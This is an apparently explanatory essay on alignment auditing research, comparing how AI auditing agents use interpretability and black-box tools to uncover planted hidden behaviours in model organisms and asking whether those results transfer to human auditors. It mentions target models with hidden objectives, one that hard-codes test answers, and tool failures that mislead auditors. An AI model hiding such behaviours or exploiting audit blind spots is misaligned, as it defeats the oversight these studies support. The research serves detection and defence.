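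SAEs and the logit lens provided little benefit on average, but SAE features had a large effect on one target, a model biased against AI regulation. The default agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs on this model, and the agent with SAE features succeeded in 8. The features pointed to AI governance, and the agent then questioned the model about specific policies. With activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the agent succeeded in 14 runs.

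One reader of the announcement saw the white-box results as meaningful evidence against using this kind of interpretability for audits, while another thought they were mainly evidence against current methods. Haiku 4.5 may also not have been good at using the tools.

### When useful output does not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also assessed each tool's output separately from the agent's investigation. Some tools produced good evidence about the hidden behaviour but did not help the agent find it, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

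The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. With prefilling, it often made the target begin with words the target would probably have used anyway. Of all the agent's failures, these most resemble a person's lack of tool familiarity, since the tool works but its user hasn't learned when to use it or what to type. However, the agent's instructions may be partly responsible, because they included the line "Do not spend turns using a tool just because it exists."

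Agents also followed misleading output. Those that read the Petri summaries asked the target roughly one question for every three that the default agent asked, and in half of the runs they pursued ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. As a result, they found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the default agent, but found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

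*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) traces a similar failure in an audit of medical models with planted biases. One model chose more aggressive treatment for young patients. With honesty steering, it mentioned lithium in a case where its normal reply did not. The auditing agent suspected a link between bipolar disorder and lithium, spent the whole budget of one run on that idea and did not test whether the patient's age mattered in any run. The agent's average score fell from 3.11 to 1.00 on a five-point scale.

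People make this kind of mistake too. One expert in Kim and colleagues' study, for example, rejected a correct explanation that they had read before the evidence. Practice may help if analysts find out afterwards which leads were false, but more time with the controls probably would not.

In other runs, the agent saw good evidence but did not work out what it meant. For the model that hard-coded test answers, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. For a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, the Petri summaries described the change in plain English, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Reading a plain summary takes no training with the tool, so this mistake looks more like a lack of expertise.

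*Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) suggests a way to measure such failures separately, for agents that can try out tools before a task. It defines three rates:

- how often an agent that has read about a tool never investigates it
- how often an investigation yields no usable evidence
- how often an agent with the evidence, and a chance to apply it, still fails to use the tool correctly

Researchers could divide an audit in the same way. Suppose an agent calls a tool in a third of its runs, gets relevant evidence in half of those, and draws the right conclusion from the evidence 60% of the time. The tool then leads to the answer in 10% of runs. Getting the agent to call the tool every time would raise this to 30%, while perfect reasoning about the evidence would raise it only to 17%.

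### Prompts and scaffolding as training

An agent without memory does not improve with practice from one run to the next. A person who ignores text completion in their first audit may try it in their fifth, after a colleague has had some success with it, but the agent will ignore it just as often in later runs unless someone changes its instructions or gives it notes from earlier ones. AuditBench therefore compares the tools at one fixed level of skill in using them, which the prompt determines.

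AuditBench's agent received documentation for every tool and a general method for investigating. The method was to keep several hypotheses open and compare each suspected trigger with similar prompts that differed in one way. This is roughly what a good tutorial gives a person, but the agent had no supervised practice.

Scaffolding raised the success rates of the three black-box tools by about 17 to 23 points. Some of this gain may reflect the value of training, since the helper model does what a skilled user would do, but the scaffolded agent also saw far more of the target's behaviour within the same 25,000-token limit. The scaffolded tools returned up to 100 responses per call, and the limit did not count tool output. A fairer test of training would give the agent better instructions for the original tools and the same number of responses.

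Giving an agent more turns or tools does not guarantee that it will use them. Wang and colleagues' agent could take 15 turns, and its instructions encouraged it to use most of them, but with chat alone it averaged 3.4. It requested SAE features in 61% of the runs that offered them and honesty steering in 25%.

### Agent ability as expertise

When the analyst is an AI agent, its general ability plays the role that expertise plays for a human analyst. A more capable agent might get more from a feature list than Haiku 4.5 did, or it might find the behaviour by chatting alone and gain nothing from the list. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents improve.

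Nobody appears to have published the full AuditBench comparison with a stronger agent, so it is unknown whether the ranking of tools would change. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tested a new tool on the benchmark with the standard agent. The tool, a small add-on that trains a model to describe its own learned behaviours, reached 59%, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. These figures seem to predate a correction to half the target models, so they are not directly comparable with the table above. Using the same agent kept the comparison between tools fair, but the study did not test whether a stronger agent would benefit as much from the new tool.

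Wang and colleagues tested whether cheaper agents could replace GPT-5 by running five of them on three target models and comparing their scores with GPT-5's. Gemma 4 31B came closest, with a mean squared error of 0.16, and became their main auditor. Llama 3.3 70B had an error of 3.63 and got the same score on all three targets, so its scores are of little use for comparing tools. Three targets is a small sample, and agents with similar scores could still rank the tools differently.

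In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) chose the stronger GPT-5.1 as the agent to reduce the risk that a weak analyst would hide a tool's value. They trained 720 models to follow hidden rules, such as when to recommend buying a car. The agent saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and wrote down what it thought the rule was. A second language model then used that rule to predict 90 more decisions. Agents with a tool received its output automatically, so they could not leave it unused.

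When the target models gave no explanation or a misleading one, methods that estimate how strongly each input affects the decision improved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. SAEs and the logit lens had also done little for Haiku 4.5, so a weak or reluctant agent probably doesn't fully explain their poor results. But Zhong and colleagues also used a different task and different target models, and did not run the same test with a weaker agent.

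### Behaviour that nobody planted

The AuditBench and *Pando* models all have planted behaviours, and narrow training can leave unusual traces that a tool detects easily. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was given a short program, and in 26 of 30 responses it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. After the researchers' system renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

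An investigating agent found thousands of behaviours and measured how edits to the prompt changed their frequency. A separate predictor agent then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that an edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers used only clear cases, in which the frequency had moved by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. They measured the value of tools against the predictor's score when it had only the conversation.

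The main score, AUROC, is the chance that the agent rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. The results for 1,294 claims about Gemma were:

| Predictor agent | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
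| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the three tools helped any of the agents, but two clearly hurt Gemini. If a study had used only Gemini, the natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of what an activation represents, would have seemed much worse than the activation oracle. The other two agents showed almost no difference between these two tools. This interaction between agent and tool is hard to attribute to general ability, because Gemini did only slightly worse than the others without tools.

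The tools did change Opus's answers. With the autoencoder, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had one. In one earlier test, a model had picked the channel name "xqc" because it was the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the agent wrongly decided that changing the default would not affect the choice. Without the descriptions, the agent had noticed where the name came from.

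To try to rule out poor tool use, Karvonen and colleagues rewrote the prompts by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight. They still found no benefit. However, their test excluded activation patching and steering, the tools best suited to questions about causes, because intervening in the model comes close to running the experiment that the agent is supposed to predict.

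A capable analyst may also need less help thinking of possible causes. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which researchers had used the autoencoder to explain strange behaviour, and described only the behaviour to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, which both predate the publication of these cases. In every case, the published cause was among the models' first three guesses at least 60% of the time. A novice might have found the autoencoder more useful.

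### Do results with agents apply to people?

There is very little direct evidence on how AI agents compare with human analysts. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that AI agents later won the same game up to 42% of the time, and that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. But with only four human teams, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate is about 19% to 99%. The comparison also measures how often each group succeeded, not how much the tools helped.

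To find out whether a tool's value to agents predicts its value to people, researchers would have to give agents and people the same targets, with and without several tools, and see whether the gains matched. No published study seems to have done this. Sheshadri and colleagues designed their agent to mirror "how a thoughtful human investigator would operate", with a research log and a list of hypotheses, but an agent that works like a person does not necessarily benefit from the same tools.

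AuditBench's results with AI agents may well not hold for human analysts. Its tools return text, often in large amounts, which an agent can read in seconds. A person might prefer a picture or a clickable grid, and the benchmark does not test whether a display is easy to read.

The 16 runs also all used Haiku 4.5, so they show how much one analyst varies between attempts, but not how much analysts differ. Adding other models would help, though models trained on similar data may miss the same things. In AuditBench, Claude models wrote the example conversations and documents, conducted the audits and judged the answers. A Claude agent may find it easier to guess behaviours that another Claude model described. Karvonen and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini partly to rule out this kind of problem.

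Using AI agents as analysts lets researchers repeat a study. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of their agent's transcripts and found that some target models often wrote an invented user message after their own reply. They traced this to a fault in the training data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. If they had tested hundreds of human specialists instead, they would probably have had to publish the flawed results with a warning.

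Developers already use agents for real audits, so agents are more than stand-ins for people. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes agents that its researchers used in the alignment assessment of Claude 4. If a developer plans to have an agent do its audits, testing a tool with that agent measures the tool's value to its intended user. The same result is much weaker evidence of the tool's value to human auditors.
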